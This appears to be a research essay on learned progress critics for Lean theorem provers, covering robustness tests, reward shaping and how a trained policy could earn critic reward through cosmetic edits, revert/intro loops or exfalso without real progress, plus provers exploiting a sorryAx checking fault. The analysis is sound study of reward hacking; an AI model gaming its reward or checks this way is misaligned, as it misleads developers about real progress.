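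A critic for tactic states would probably lose more by giving up names. E receives the relevant axioms as part of each problem, so the graph version can infer from an axiom that a nameless function is commutative. But a Lean tactic state doesn't list the facts about multiplication. If a critic can't tell that `*` means multiplication, or that x is a real number rather than a natural number, it often can't tell whether the target is true. Removing names also leaves other surface features in place. To make up for the lost names, Jakubův and colleagues gave the first version extra inputs such as the number of variables in a statement and the number of axioms in the problem.

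A compromise would be to standardise the local names but keep the library's, so that every state has variables x1, x2 and hypotheses h1, h2. The critic's score then couldn't change when a prover renames a variable or hypothesis. Judging by Passport, the critic would probably lose little, only the occasional useful hint from names like `hd` and `tl`. Notation is harder to standardise, because a program would have to choose one form for each expression that can be written in several ways, and the form that makes states easiest to compare may not be the one used in Mathlib's lemmas.

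## How can one tell whether a critic relies on surface features?

The most direct experiment would change how a tactic state looks without changing its mathematics, then check whether a proof-progress critic's score changes. No one appears to have published this experiment on critics for formal proofs, though researchers have run close equivalents on reward models for chat and informal mathematics.

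Some developers clearly expect critics to be misled by surface features. *IneqAgent* (2026) describes a system that proves inequalities in Lean and uses a language model to judge progress. The model compares a partial proof with its previous version and scores the change from 0 to 1. The prompt includes instructions not to reward longer text, cosmetic edits or the removal of a `sorry` without a valid proof. These instructions are sensible, but the model may not follow them, so one would have to test whether they work.

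### Why high accuracy can't settle it

The usual evidence for a critic is its accuracy on theorems it hasn't seen. George and colleagues tested their critic this way, but its training and test states all come from successful proofs by the same prover. A shortcut such as judging a state by its size can therefore work equally well on both sets. Only large but easy states, or small but hard ones, can reveal this shortcut, and an ordinary test set may contain few of them.

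In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of a model relying on surface features, though outside theorem proving. In RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the model must pick the better of two responses. In every mathematics problem, the better response had its final answer in a box, and the worse one had its answer under the heading "Answer". One reward model picked the better response in 95% of these problems. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, its accuracy fell to 73%.

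Theoretical results have the same limit. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) gives conditions under which a model that learns the value of each tactic from past data will produce a successful prover. One condition is that the training data and the prover's choices stay within the same region of states. Another is that states with similar representations have similar chances of success. This second condition can fail badly when the representation is the printed text, as it does for the states after `clear h₂` and `clear h₃`.

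### A paired-state test

A direct test could work like this:

1. Take a tactic state, from a failed search as well as from a successful proof.
2. Make one edit to it.
3. Have Lean check that each version can be derived from the other.
4. Score both versions with the critic.
5. Run the same prover many times on both versions, and record how often it succeeds and how long its proofs are.

Lean does half of the third step automatically, because when it accepts a tactic, any proof of the new state completes a proof of the old one. The tester has to do the other half by recovering the old state from the new one. After `clear h₃`, the line `have h₃ : x ≤ 7 := by linarith` does this by proving the deleted hypothesis from the others. Olejniczak and colleagues certified their rewrites of miniF2F piece by piece in a similar way.

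Comparing the printed text is a weaker check. The tutoring system in *LeanTutor* (2026) renames variables by their position in the list and then compares the two states. This can recognise a renamed variable, but it can't detect that x·x and x² are equal.

If the critic also reads the tactic history, as one version of LeanProgress does, both versions of the tactic state should come with the same history. Otherwise, adding `clear h₃` to the history could change the score just by making the proof look one step further along.

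The fifth step is there because a harmless edit can still make a proof easier or harder to find, as when `nlinarith` has fewer hypotheses to multiply. Existing tools such as *LeanTree* can start a search from any intermediate state. But the prover must not use the critic under test to guide its search. If it did, a mistaken score could change the success rate and so appear correct.

The test also needs harmful edits and useful steps as controls. Here is how three imaginary critics would respond to the running example:

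| Critic | `clear h₃` (harmless) | `clear h₂` (harmful) | `constructor` (useful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every state the same score | No change | No change | No change |
| Prefers shorter states | Better | Better | Worse |
| Tracks the remaining steps | No change | Worst possible | Better |

A critic that ignores its input would score perfectly on a test made up only of harmless edits, so the test also needs harmful ones. For each harmful edit, Lean should check a counterexample, such as x = 2 and y = 2 after `clear h₂`. The tester's failure to recover the old state isn't enough, since a cleverer derivation might exist.

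### What to measure

The simplest measure is the mean change in score. If S is the critic's score, with higher scores for states it considers closer to a proof, then over n pairs this is

mean change = (1/n) · Σ [S(edited state) − S(original state)]

Rises and falls can cancel in this average. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested process reward models, which score the steps of informal solutions. When solutions were padded with redundant steps, the mean score from Math-Shepherd, one of these models, fell by 0.027, yet 22.4% of the solutions gained more than 10%. The mean absolute change would reveal such shifts. So would the share of states with a large gain, although a relative threshold like 10% also counts a trivial rise from 0.010 to 0.012. For a critic that predicts a number of steps, a threshold of one whole step would be easier to interpret.

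A search mostly uses a critic to order states, so how often an edit changes that order also matters. The tester can take pairs of states from the same search, make a reversible edit to one state in each pair, and count how often the order flips. Nearly tied states will flip after almost any change, so the pairs that matter most are those where one state is clearly easier for the prover.

The third measure is how much of the variation in the critic's scores goal count and length alone can explain. A high figure does not by itself show that the critic relies on these features, because they may also predict the true number of steps left. In the ten invented training states used earlier to illustrate a line-counting critic, the number of lines explains 97% of the variation in the true number of steps left. Length would therefore explain 97% of the variation in a perfect critic's scores, compared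 with 100% for the line counter. A feature-only baseline like GamePad's cannot show reliance either, because it measures how well size predicts the labels, not whether a particular critic uses size.

The edited pairs are more informative because a reversible edit can change a state's length a lot while hardly changing its real difficulty. If the critic's score still rises whenever the text gets shorter, the amount of mathematics left can't explain the rise.

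### A worked case

Suppose a critic predicts that a state needs eight more steps, and that clearing a redundant hypothesis lowers the prediction to five. A prover then makes 100 attempts at each version. It succeeds 40 times on the original and 42 times on the edited version, and the proofs it finds have the same average length for both.

The difference in success rate is 2 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is

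√(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.42 × 0.58/100) ≈ 0.070

or about 7 points. The difference is therefore well within sampling error. But this doesn't show that the edit had no effect. The usual 95% range runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 16, so clearing the hypothesis could still have helped noticeably.

If every step is equally likely to succeed, a prover with a 40% chance of completing eight steps has about a 56% chance of completing five. The critic's prediction therefore implies a rise of about 16 percentage points, which is just outside the range. The assumption is crude, though, so this is only weak evidence against the critic.

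The proof lengths are better evidence because they are closer to what the critic predicts. Suppose the found proofs average eight steps in both versions, with a standard deviation of two. The standard error of the difference is about 0.44 steps, so a real saving of three steps would be easy to detect. In that case, the critic's prediction was about right before the edit and too optimistic after it.

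If the found proofs average five steps in both versions, however, the critic's first prediction was wrong and the edit corrected it. The two predictions are inconsistent in either case, but only a comparison with the lengths of the found proofs shows which one is wrong. These lengths only estimate the work left for this prover, because they come from successful attempts and the prover may have missed a shorter proof.

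One can reasonably conclude that the critic was too sensitive to this edit on this state. The change in its score could have come from the length of the text, the number of hypotheses or something about the deleted hypothesis. To find out which, the tester could replace the hypothesis with another redundant one of the same length, or keep it and shorten its name.

A result from one state could also be a fluke. Reducing the standard error of the success rates to one percentage point would take nearly 5,000 attempts per version. Spreading these over 50 states, with 100 attempts each, would be much more useful than making them all on one state.

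### The nearest completed tests

reWordBench is the closest completed test of learned reward models in general. Wu and colleagues started with RewardBench's nearly 3,000 pairs of responses and applied 28 kinds of edit, each to the items it suited. Some used fixed templates, some imitated everyday noise such as typos, and others targeted code, mathematics or safety. They then measured how often ten leading reward models still preferred the better response. Random guessing would score 50%. The table shows three of the models:

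| Edit | Skywork-Reward, 8B | InternLM2-Reward, 20B | Skywork-Critic, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotation marks around the text | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Rename variables and remove spaces in code | 93% → 91% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 96% |
| Swap the answer formats in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| Append the other response's code where it never runs | 93% → 15% | 96% → 39% | 99% → 49% |

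Compressing the code is the nearest equivalent to renaming variables in a tactic state. It did little harm to these three models, but another lost 18 points. The unused code is a little like an unused hypothesis, since neither affects the result, but it is a much harsher test because the right and wrong answers each contain the other as unused code.

The classifier that did best on the original responses was no longer the best after 18 of the 28 edits, so robustness needs to be measured separately. However, a language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand, so some paraphrases may have changed the meaning. Lean's checks would avoid this problem.

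Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. On ordinary chat, this reduced the average drop in accuracy caused by edits from 15.3 points to 7.9, although accuracy on the original responses fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. The benefit extended to edits that were not in the training data. A fair test of a critic trained this way would likewise include kinds of edit left out of its training.

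Two studies from 2026 apply the idea to process reward models, which are closer to proof-progress critics. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, included both harmless and harmful edits. The table gives the mean change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Edit to the problem or solution | Should the score fall? | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
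| Rephrase the steps | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Reorder the text within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to the solution | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models look excellent on the harmless edits alone, but the harmful edits show large gaps. Removing the question barely lowers Qwen's score, even though a solution can only be correct as an answer to some question. This is somewhat like a critic that doesn't react to the loss of an essential hypothesis.

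Tiwari and colleagues say that Skywork reliably penalises unrelated questions and that Qwen mostly misses them, but the averages in their table don't fit this description. They also inspected by hand only the pairs whose scores changed by more than 0.5 and removed the flawed ones, which could make the models look more consistent than they are.

Shihab and colleagues tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions by inserting redundant steps, reordering independent steps, or adding phrases such as "clearly". Their results for the same Qwen model are much less reassuring. Padding raised its score by more than 10% on 47.6% of the solutions, the highest rate of the five models, even though its original scores correlated most strongly with correctness.

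The two studies may be compatible. Tiwari and colleagues reworded existing steps and used the lowest step score as Qwen's score for the whole solution. Shihab and colleagues added steps and assumed in their analysis that a solution's score is the average of its step scores. If four steps average 0.6 and two restatements score 0.9 each, the average rises to 0.7 without any new reasoning. The lowest score wouldn't rise, as long as the original steps kept their scores. A test result can therefore depend on how a system combines step scores as well as on the model that produces them.

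### Are edited states a fair test?

A critic's score may change sharply on an edited state because the state is unlike its training data, rather than because the critic relies on length or names. Any learned model can make mistakes on unfamiliar input.

Not all edited states are strange, however. The running example without x ≤ 7 is arguably more natural than the original, since few people would state the theorem with that hypothesis. A tester could also compare edits that are about equally unusual but change the length in opposite directions, such as deleting one redundant inequality and adding another. If the score rises after the deletion and falls after the addition, a preference for short states would explain the pattern, while unfamiliarity alone gives no obvious reason for it.

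Shihab and colleagues used a control of this sort. Inserting neutral filler reduced the correlation between Math-Shepherd's scores and correctness by 0.012, whereas inserting redundant mathematical steps reduced it by 0.128. They call the effect of filler statistically insignificant, although it exceeds their margin of error of 0.005. Still, filler had less than a tenth of the effect of redundant steps, so extra text alone can't explain most of the drop those steps caused.

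The objection has some force when a critic only guides a search, because the policy may almost never produce such states. It is much weaker when the critic's score is a training reward, because training can make rare states common if the critic scores them highly.

Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy to raise the score of a Skywork process reward model, then applied their rephrasing edit to the policy's solutions. On problems outside the training set, training raised the mean score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, which removed 43% of the gain. On ordinary solutions, the same kind of edit had changed Skywork's mean score by only 0.02. That earlier test used the 7-billion-parameter model and the training run used the 1.5-billion-parameter one, so the comparison isn't clean. But it suggests that rephrasing can change a reward model's scores much more on text from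 a policy trained against it than on ordinary text.

A critic used as a reward therefore needs to be retested on the policy's own states during training. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) reports a similar check of a model that predicts whether Lean will accept a complete proof. The model's predictions were compared with Lean's verdicts on everything the policy wrote at training steps 25, 125 and 250. Lean can't measure how far a state is from a proof, so each check of a progress critic would require new edited pairs and new prover runs.

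## How could a policy earn critic reward without getting closer to a proof?

George and colleagues have only proposed using their critic's predictions as a training reward, so we have to work out the effects of such a reward with invented numbers.

Suppose a proof needs eight more tactics and the critic predicts this correctly. A cosmetic edit, such as clearing a redundant hypothesis, then lowers the prediction to five, although the proof still needs eight. An error of this size would be ordinary, since LeanProgress's predictions are off by about three steps on average for proofs of six to ten steps. If the score S is minus the predicted number of remaining steps, the edit raises S from −8 to −5. A finished proof has S = 0.

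### Three reward formulas

After each tactic, a training program could pay one of these progress rewards:

- the score of the new state, S(new)
- the change in score, S(new) − S(old)
- the change in score, but only if it is an improvement: max(0, S(new) − S(old))

A reward based on the change in the critic's score S is potential-based, with S as the potential. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a paper on robot locomotion, calls using the score itself as the reward "direct reward shaping".

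The table shows the total progress reward for six attempts at the theorem, with a limit of 20 tactics and no separate reward for success. When the policy makes the edit and then proves the theorem, the prediction stays at five until five tactics really are left.

| Attempt | Pay the score | Pay the change | Pay only improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the theorem in 8 tactics | −28 | 8 | 8 |
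| Make the edit, then prove the theorem | −30 | 8 | 8 |
| Run 20 tactics that don't affect the prediction | −160 | 0 | 0 |
| Make the edit, then run 19 such tactics | −100 | 3 | 3 |
| Make and undo the edit ten times | −130 | 0 | 30 |
| Lean rejects the first tactic and the attempt ends | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using the critic's score as the reward at each state counts the same mistake repeatedly. In an attempt that times out, the edit adds 60 points because 20 states score −5 instead of −8. This reward also favours giving up, since an attempt that fails immediately gets 0 and a complete proof gets −28. Adding a success reward above 28 would make a complete proof score higher than quitting, but this only helps if the policy can prove the theorem.

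If the critic predicts a chance of success instead, every score is positive and the incentive reverses. Twenty idle states scored at 0.5 each earn 10 in total, while an eight-tactic proof can earn at most 8. Both patterns have counterparts in informal mathematics. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that padded its solutions, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also mentions solutions with extremely few steps.

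### Undoing and redoing an edit

Rewarding only improvements in the critic's prediction, to avoid punishing exploration, lets a policy collect the same reward repeatedly. In the running example, `revert h₃` moves the hypothesis x ≤ 7 into the target, which then begins with `x ≤ 7 →`, and `intro h₃` moves it back. Suppose a critic gives lower predictions for states with fewer hypotheses, so its prediction falls from eight to five after `revert` and returns to eight after `intro`. The policy gains 3 from each `revert` and loses nothing from each `intro`. Ten rounds earn 30, almost four times as much as proving the theorem.

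A large success reward doesn't remove this incentive. With 20 tactics available, the policy can go through six rounds and still prove the theorem with the remaining eight. If success is worth 100, this earns 126, compared with 108 for the direct proof.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an example with a bicycle. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If every move towards the goal adds an extra 3, one move forward and one back total 1, so riding in circles forever earns more than reaching the goal. If every move away also subtracts an extra 3, the two moves total −2, the same as without the extra rewards.

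Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state the general rule that, without discounting, the extra rewards around any cycle should add up to zero. A reward equal to the change in score always satisfies this rule, because the score must lose whatever it gained to return to its old value.

A filter against repeated printouts, like Reaper-1's, would stop only the simplest loops, because `intro h₄` gives the returning hypothesis a new name.

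A policy could also exploit a critic that reads the tactic history. Running `revert` and then `intro` restores the original tactic state but makes the history two tactics longer. If the critic gives longer histories higher scores, its score may rise a little each time the policy repeats the pair. The policy could then earn reward without making progress, even when the reward is the change in the critic's score.

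### What potential-based rewards guarantee

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that, under certain conditions, paying the change in score doesn't alter which policies are best. Their formula for the extra reward is

F = γ · S(new) − S(old)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that determines how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. If the original reward is for verified proofs alone, the policies that earn the most with F added are the same ones that earned the most without it. This holds even if the critic is very inaccurate.

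Klassen's version of the proof shows that adding F subtracts the current state's score from the long-run value of every available tactic, so the ranking of the tactics doesn't change. Adding F also subtracts this score from the value of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- The score has to depend only on the state. For a critic that reads the tactic history, the history counts as part of the state.
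- The formula has to use the same γ as the training. If γ is 0.99 but the program pays the plain difference S(new) − S(old), a policy can make the edit now and undo it 20 tactics later. It gains 3 and then loses 3, but the loss counts for only 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 as much, so the policy comes out 0.55 ahead.
- When γ is 1, every attempt has to end eventually, and the final state needs a score of zero.

Ng and colleagues also showed that potential-based rewards are the only extra rewards that are safe without further assumptions about the task. A developer who knows more about the task may be able to use others safely.

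The theorem covers which policies are best but not how quickly training finds them. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, because this makes learning easy. A critic that overrates cosmetic edits could still slow training by steering the policy toward them at first.

### Attempts that run out of time

Proof attempts usually have a limit on steps or time, and this is where a training program can easily lose the guarantee. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the rewards over an attempt of N steps. The intermediate scores cancel, which leaves

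total reward = original reward + γᴺ · S(final) − S(first)

All attempts at a theorem start with the same score, but the policy can influence the final score. With γ = 1, a finished proof earns 0 − (−8) = 8 in progress reward, with or without the cosmetic edit. An attempt that makes the edit and then times out earns −5 − (−8) = 3, although it is no closer to a proof. The edit therefore increases progress reward only when the attempt fails.

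Grześ gives an example in which the final score changes the best policy. One ending is worth 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while another is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. For any γ above 10/99 (about 0.1), the policy earns more by choosing the ending worth 0.

His solution is to set the score to zero wherever an attempt stops, including at a step limit. The same state keeps its ordinary score when it occurs in the middle of another attempt. In the invented example, the attempt that made the edit now earns 3 for the edit and 0 − (−5) = 5 when it times out. An attempt that stayed at −8 earns nothing until it times out, then 8. With this rule, rewarding the change in score gives all six attempts in the table a total of 8, so the edit adds nothing to the total.

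Giving no reward for the last tactic, which Grześ had suggested in earlier work, doesn't solve the problem, because the policy has already received the 3 points for the edit by then.

Giving a failed attempt a reward of 8 is not a problem, because every attempt gets the same amount. Grześ shows that any constant final score works when γ is 1. Using −8 for every ending in the example would make all the totals 0. The constant has to apply to finished proofs too, because any difference would act as an additional reward for success. That would probably do little harm here, because it would depend only on whether Lean accepted the proof.

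The drawback of this solution is that if every attempt earns the same progress reward, the total doesn't show whether a proof was nearly complete or hopeless. The reward can still help a method that learns from individual steps, because it gives feedback before the attempt ends. But it has no effect on a method that only compares the totals of different attempts.

The theorem's guarantee also doesn't hold for a method that credits each tactic with only its immediate reward. The cosmetic edit then keeps its 3 points, and the correction is applied to whichever tactic comes last. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* assigns its tactic rewards this way. In its experiments, a version that added up later rewards trained less stably and solved 57.5% of miniF2F problems with 64 attempts, compared with 59.2% for the main version.

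The rewards in that paper come from fixed rules applied to Lean's output, so there is no critic for a policy to mislead. The paper interprets these rewards as approximately potential-based but explicitly claims no formal guarantee. The same opening tactic gets a reward of 1 if the proof succeeds and −0.05 if a later tactic fails, so no single score for each state could produce both rewards. A developer who replaced the rules with a critic's score would need to deal with the lack of that guarantee.

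### Why hard theorems are most exposed

Many provers learn by comparing several attempts at the same theorem. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

As with LeanListener's tactics, training favours the attempts that score above their group's average.

Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail. If only success earns a reward, they all get 0, so there is no difference for the policy to learn from. Now suppose the program also pays the change in score, without correcting for time-outs, and two of the attempts made the cosmetic edit. Those two earn 3 and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 1.30, which gives these advantages:

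| Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Two with the edit | 3 | (3 − 0.75)/1.30 ≈ +1.73 |
| Six without it | 0 | (0 − 0.75)/1.30 ≈ −0.58 |

GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to all of its text, so training makes everything in the two edited attempts more likely. Over many groups, the effects on unrelated tactics should tend to average out, while the effect on the edit should tend to accumulate because the edit keeps appearing in the attempts with higher rewards. Training also makes the other six attempts less likely, even if one contained a useful idea that the critic missed.

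A simplified calculation shows how the edit could spread. Suppose the policy's only choice is whether to make the edit, and it does so with probability p. If each group contains the expected share of edited attempts, the average update raises the log-odds of the edit by √(p(1 − p)) times the step size. Starting from p = 25% with a step size of 1, three updates raise p to 34%, then 45%, then 58%. Real training uses much smaller steps, so it would need many more updates, but the edit would become more frequent in the same way.

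Making the progress reward smaller doesn't help in a group like this. If the edit earned 0.03 instead of 3, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and the advantages would still be +1.73 and −0.58. The size of the success reward doesn't matter either, because no attempt has earned it.

The edit has much less influence on an easier theorem. Suppose success is worth 20, four attempts succeed, and one of the four failures includes the edit. Each success earns 28, including the change in score, and has an advantage of about +1.00. The failure with the edit has an advantage of −0.83, and the other failures have −1.05. The edit raises a failed attempt's advantage by 0.22 instead of 2.31, and training still discourages that attempt because its advantage is negative.

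On hard theorems, a group of eight attempts often contains no successes. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, all eight fail only 0.4% of the time. With a 10% chance, they all fail 43% of the time, and with a 1% chance, 92%. Developers would most want a progress reward for these hard theorems, because the success reward provides so little information.

Real progress on a hard theorem would also earn reward, and a good critic might give it more reward than a cosmetic edit. But the policy may rarely make such progress, while it can clear a hypothesis at any time. Cosmetic edits could therefore account for most of the differences in reward.

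Some reward schemes avoid this amplification. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning* divides the success reward, but not the tactic rewards, by the group's standard deviation. When every attempt fails, each valid tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and each tactic from the first error onwards gets −0.1. A cosmetic edit and a useful step both get −0.05, so the policy has no reason to prefer the edit.

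But these rules can't detect useful steps either. In one of the paper's examples, the policy applies an assumption about an unknown function to nine pairs of numbers, then calls `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic that can't solve the rest of the problem. Only the call to `omega` counts as an error, although none of the earlier steps made meaningful progress.

In this scheme, an attempt that takes Lean more than 15 seconds to check gets a reward of 0. In a group where every attempt fails, 0 is slightly better than the penalties for an ordinary failure, so the policy has a small incentive to produce attempts that time out. The paper doesn't report this behaviour, and average proof length stayed stable during training.

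Gao and colleagues propose a similar restriction for learned reward models. Their Clip method subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0 and a step that scores 0.6 gets -0.3. A policy can't gain reward by padding, but it could avoid penalties by writing fewer steps. Their Delta method uses the differences between adjacent steps' scores, which keeps the total bounded however many steps the solution has.

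### Which edits could pay, and what limits them?

The edits that earn reward could differ depending on the critic's errors. The pairings below are hypothetical, and the last column assumes that the program rewards the change in score without correcting for time-outs.

| Critic's error | Edit that exploits it | How long it can keep paying |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers short states | Clear redundant hypotheses | Until none are left |
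| Prefers few hypotheses | Move hypotheses into the target with `revert` | Until none are left |
| Prefers short targets | Abbreviate terms with `set` | Until the target is short |
| Prefers few open goals | State two intermediate facts as one | Once for each pair |
| Takes the name `this` as a sign of progress | Restate a hypothesis with `have` | Probably once |
| Assumes that a target of False is provable | Use `exfalso` | Once, often at the cost of the proof |
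| Takes a long tactic history as progress | Run any harmless tactic | Possibly up to the step limit |

This formula limits the total progress reward to the critic's first prediction. If that prediction is eight steps, an attempt can earn at most 8, and a failed attempt could earn that much only if the critic mistook its last state for a finished proof. If only improvements are rewarded, the total is limited only by the number of tactics the policy can run.

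A step limit discourages cosmetic edits when it leaves few spare steps. An eight-tactic proof fits within a limit of 20 even after 12 edits, but with a limit of eight, a single edit makes the proof impossible to finish. A tight limit also rules out longer proofs, so it's a poor choice for hard theorems.

A large success reward helps more against lossy edits. Suppose success is worth 100, and `exfalso` makes the theorem unprovable but earns 7 by lowering the prediction from eight to one. An honest attempt earns 108 if it succeeds and, for simplicity, nothing if it fails. `exfalso` then earns more on average when the chance of success is below 7/108, or about 6.5%. Raising the success reward to 1,000 lowers this threshold to about 0.7%. Some theorems will be so hard that the chance of success is below the threshold whatever the success reward is.

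Lossy edits may also reduce the policy's reward on other theorems. If it starts using `exfalso` everywhere, it will miss proofs it could have found, and the lost success reward will discourage the habit. But the policy could learn to use `exfalso` only on theorems that look hard, where it had little chance of earning that reward anyway.

The reward discourages reversible edits less, because the policy can still finish the proof afterwards. If it does, it earns 108 as before, and if it fails, it keeps the 3 points from the edit. The edit reduces expected reward only to the extent that the wasted tactic makes success less likely. For a policy with a 5% chance of success, the edit would have to lower that chance by about 2.7 percentage points, or more than half, before expected reward fell.

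### What harm would this do?

A policy can't use any of these methods to get a false theorem past Lean's kernel, but they waste training and search, and they produce a policy that tends to tidy states instead of proving theorems. If a policy habitually spends five of its 20 tactics on tidying, it can't finish a proof that needs more than 15. On a hard theorem, training with this critic reward could be worse than having no learning signal.

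The waste could grow if the same critic also guided the search. The policy would produce more of the states that the critic overrates, and the search would explore those states first. When George and colleagues ranked states only by their critic's predictions, the search proved 18.5% of the test theorems, less than half as many as with the policy's probabilities alone. Nobody had trained that policy to raise the critic's score, so this isn't evidence of exploitation, but it suggests that following this critic closely would lead the search to prove fewer theorems.

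Developers could correct some of the critic's mistakes by retraining it on the policy's new proofs. If a proof starts with the cosmetic edit and then takes eight more tactics, the edited state gets the label 8, which contradicts the critic's prediction of five. But LeanProgress's labelling procedure would discard this example if the search had also found the shorter, direct proof. It also excludes failed attempts, so retraining would not correct the critic on the theorems where the edit earns the most reward.

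## Has this kind of exploitation been observed?

Direct evidence would come from training a prover on a learned critic's score and then reading its tactics to see whether it had learned edits that raise the score without bringing the proof closer to completion. LeanProgress and Reaper-1 can't provide this evidence because neither rewards its policy with the critic's score. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* describes one obstacle to such experiments, which is that learned reward models for individual steps need large sets of labelled steps, and no such dataset seems to exist for Lean. LeanProgress's labels partly avoid this problem because a search program can produce them automatically.

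### Searches that follow a critic

A search doesn't change the policy, but it can pick out the states that a critic overrates. George and colleagues varied how closely their search followed the critic. It ranks each state by

C = α · N + (1 − α) · P

Here P adds up the log-probabilities that the policy gave to the tactics leading to the state. N is minus twice the predicted number of remaining steps, divided by the maximum number of steps, so it should lie between −2 and 0. The weight α sets the critic's influence. The table gives the share of Mathlib test theorems proved, with the standard deviation over three runs:

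| Weight on the critic (α) | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| 0 (tactic probabilities alone) | 41.4% ± 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 45.2% ± 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 44.5% ± 0.5 |
| 1 (critic alone) | 18.5% ± 1.1 |

If giving the critic too much weight led the search to exploit its errors, one would expect success to rise and then fall as the weight increased. But success could also peak at an intermediate weight without any exploitation, because two imperfect guides often work best in combination. The difference between 0.2 and 0.5 is also about as large as the variation between runs. The collapse when the critic is used alone is the result that needs explaining.

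Ordinary prediction errors could cause much of it. Suppose the critic wrongly rates 5% of dead ends as one step from completion. If its errors are independent, a search with 32 dead ends to choose from has an 81% chance of including at least one that is misrated this way, and a search that follows only the critic will try such a state first. This could happen even if the errors were entirely random and had nothing to do with length, names or the number of goals.

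With the critic alone (a weight of 1), the search also loses the policy's ranking of tactics, although the policy still proposes them. That ranking keeps the search from going too deep, because each additional tactic lowers P. If each tactic lowers P by 0.5, the difference between the critic's best and worst possible predictions can offset four tactics at a weight of 0.5 and one at 0.2. At a weight of 1, there is no penalty for extra tactics, so the search can follow a branch indefinitely as long as the critic keeps predicting that the end is near. This would explain why the results at 0.2 and 0.5 are so similar and the result at 1 is so much worse.

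Ties may add to the problem. The critic predicts whole numbers, so many states probably get the same prediction, and without P the search has no good way to choose between them.

George and colleagues also replaced DeepSeek Coder with Qwen 2.5 Coder as the critic's base model, which raised the share of exact predictions from 75.8% to 79.4% and the share of theorems proved from 45.2% to 46.4%. This fits the idea that prediction errors matter, but the evidence is weak because the gain of 1.2 percentage points in theorems proved is only about twice the standard deviation between runs.

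George and colleagues also varied the number of tactics sampled, but only with the critic weighted at 0.2. The search proved 42.9%, 45.2% and 47.2% of the theorems with 8, 32 and 128 samples. More candidates give the critic more chances to overrate one, so at this weight the extra candidates helped more than the critic's mistakes hurt. The tactic probabilities still limit the critic's influence at 0.2, so the same comparison with the critic alone would be much more informative.

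Surface features could still be a cause of the collapse. Testing this would require checking whether the states that the critic-only search explored first were shorter or had fewer hypotheses than other states that were equally hard to prove. George and colleagues report how many theorems each search proved but not which states it explored. Liang and colleagues describe what their critic in MPS-Prover favoured, including common tactics such as `simp_all` and some unprovable states, but they too used the critic only for search.

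Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested a search with a different kind of critic. Their critic is a language model that rates a proposed subgoal, written in ordinary language, from 0 to 100. It never sees a tactic state. For each of 16 subgoals, a prover writes two complete Lean proofs, which makes 32 attempts per theorem. The table gives the percentage of miniF2F problems solved, averaged over five runs:

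| Method | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 32 independent attempts | 75.2 | 82.4 |
| All 16 subgoals proposed at once | 74.5 | 81.7 |
| Breadth-first search, critic alone | 75.4 | 82.7 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, critic alone | 73.7 | 81.6 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, critic and Lean's verdicts | 77.1 | 84.2 |

With the critic alone, the tree search did slightly worse than independent attempts. The critic may have misled it, but some of the loss may come from the subgoals themselves, because proposing them all at once, without any guided search, also did slightly worse. The breadth-first search was guided by the same critic and did no worse than independent attempts.

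Adding Lean's verdicts to the reward raises the scores by about three points, but this gain is hard to interpret. The description suggests that an attempt that compiles is already a proof of the theorem. If so, this part of the reward stays at zero until the theorem has been solved, and it shouldn't help the search solve more theorems. Something else may differ between the two versions, so I would not read the comparison as a measure of how badly the critic misjudges subgoals.

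Vamshi and Yang also found that some of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's proofs compiled even though they depended on the placeholder `sorryAx`. These proofs exploited a fault in how finished proofs were checked, whereas a policy that exploits a critic inflates an estimate of progress while Lean works correctly.

### Scores for the structure of a proof

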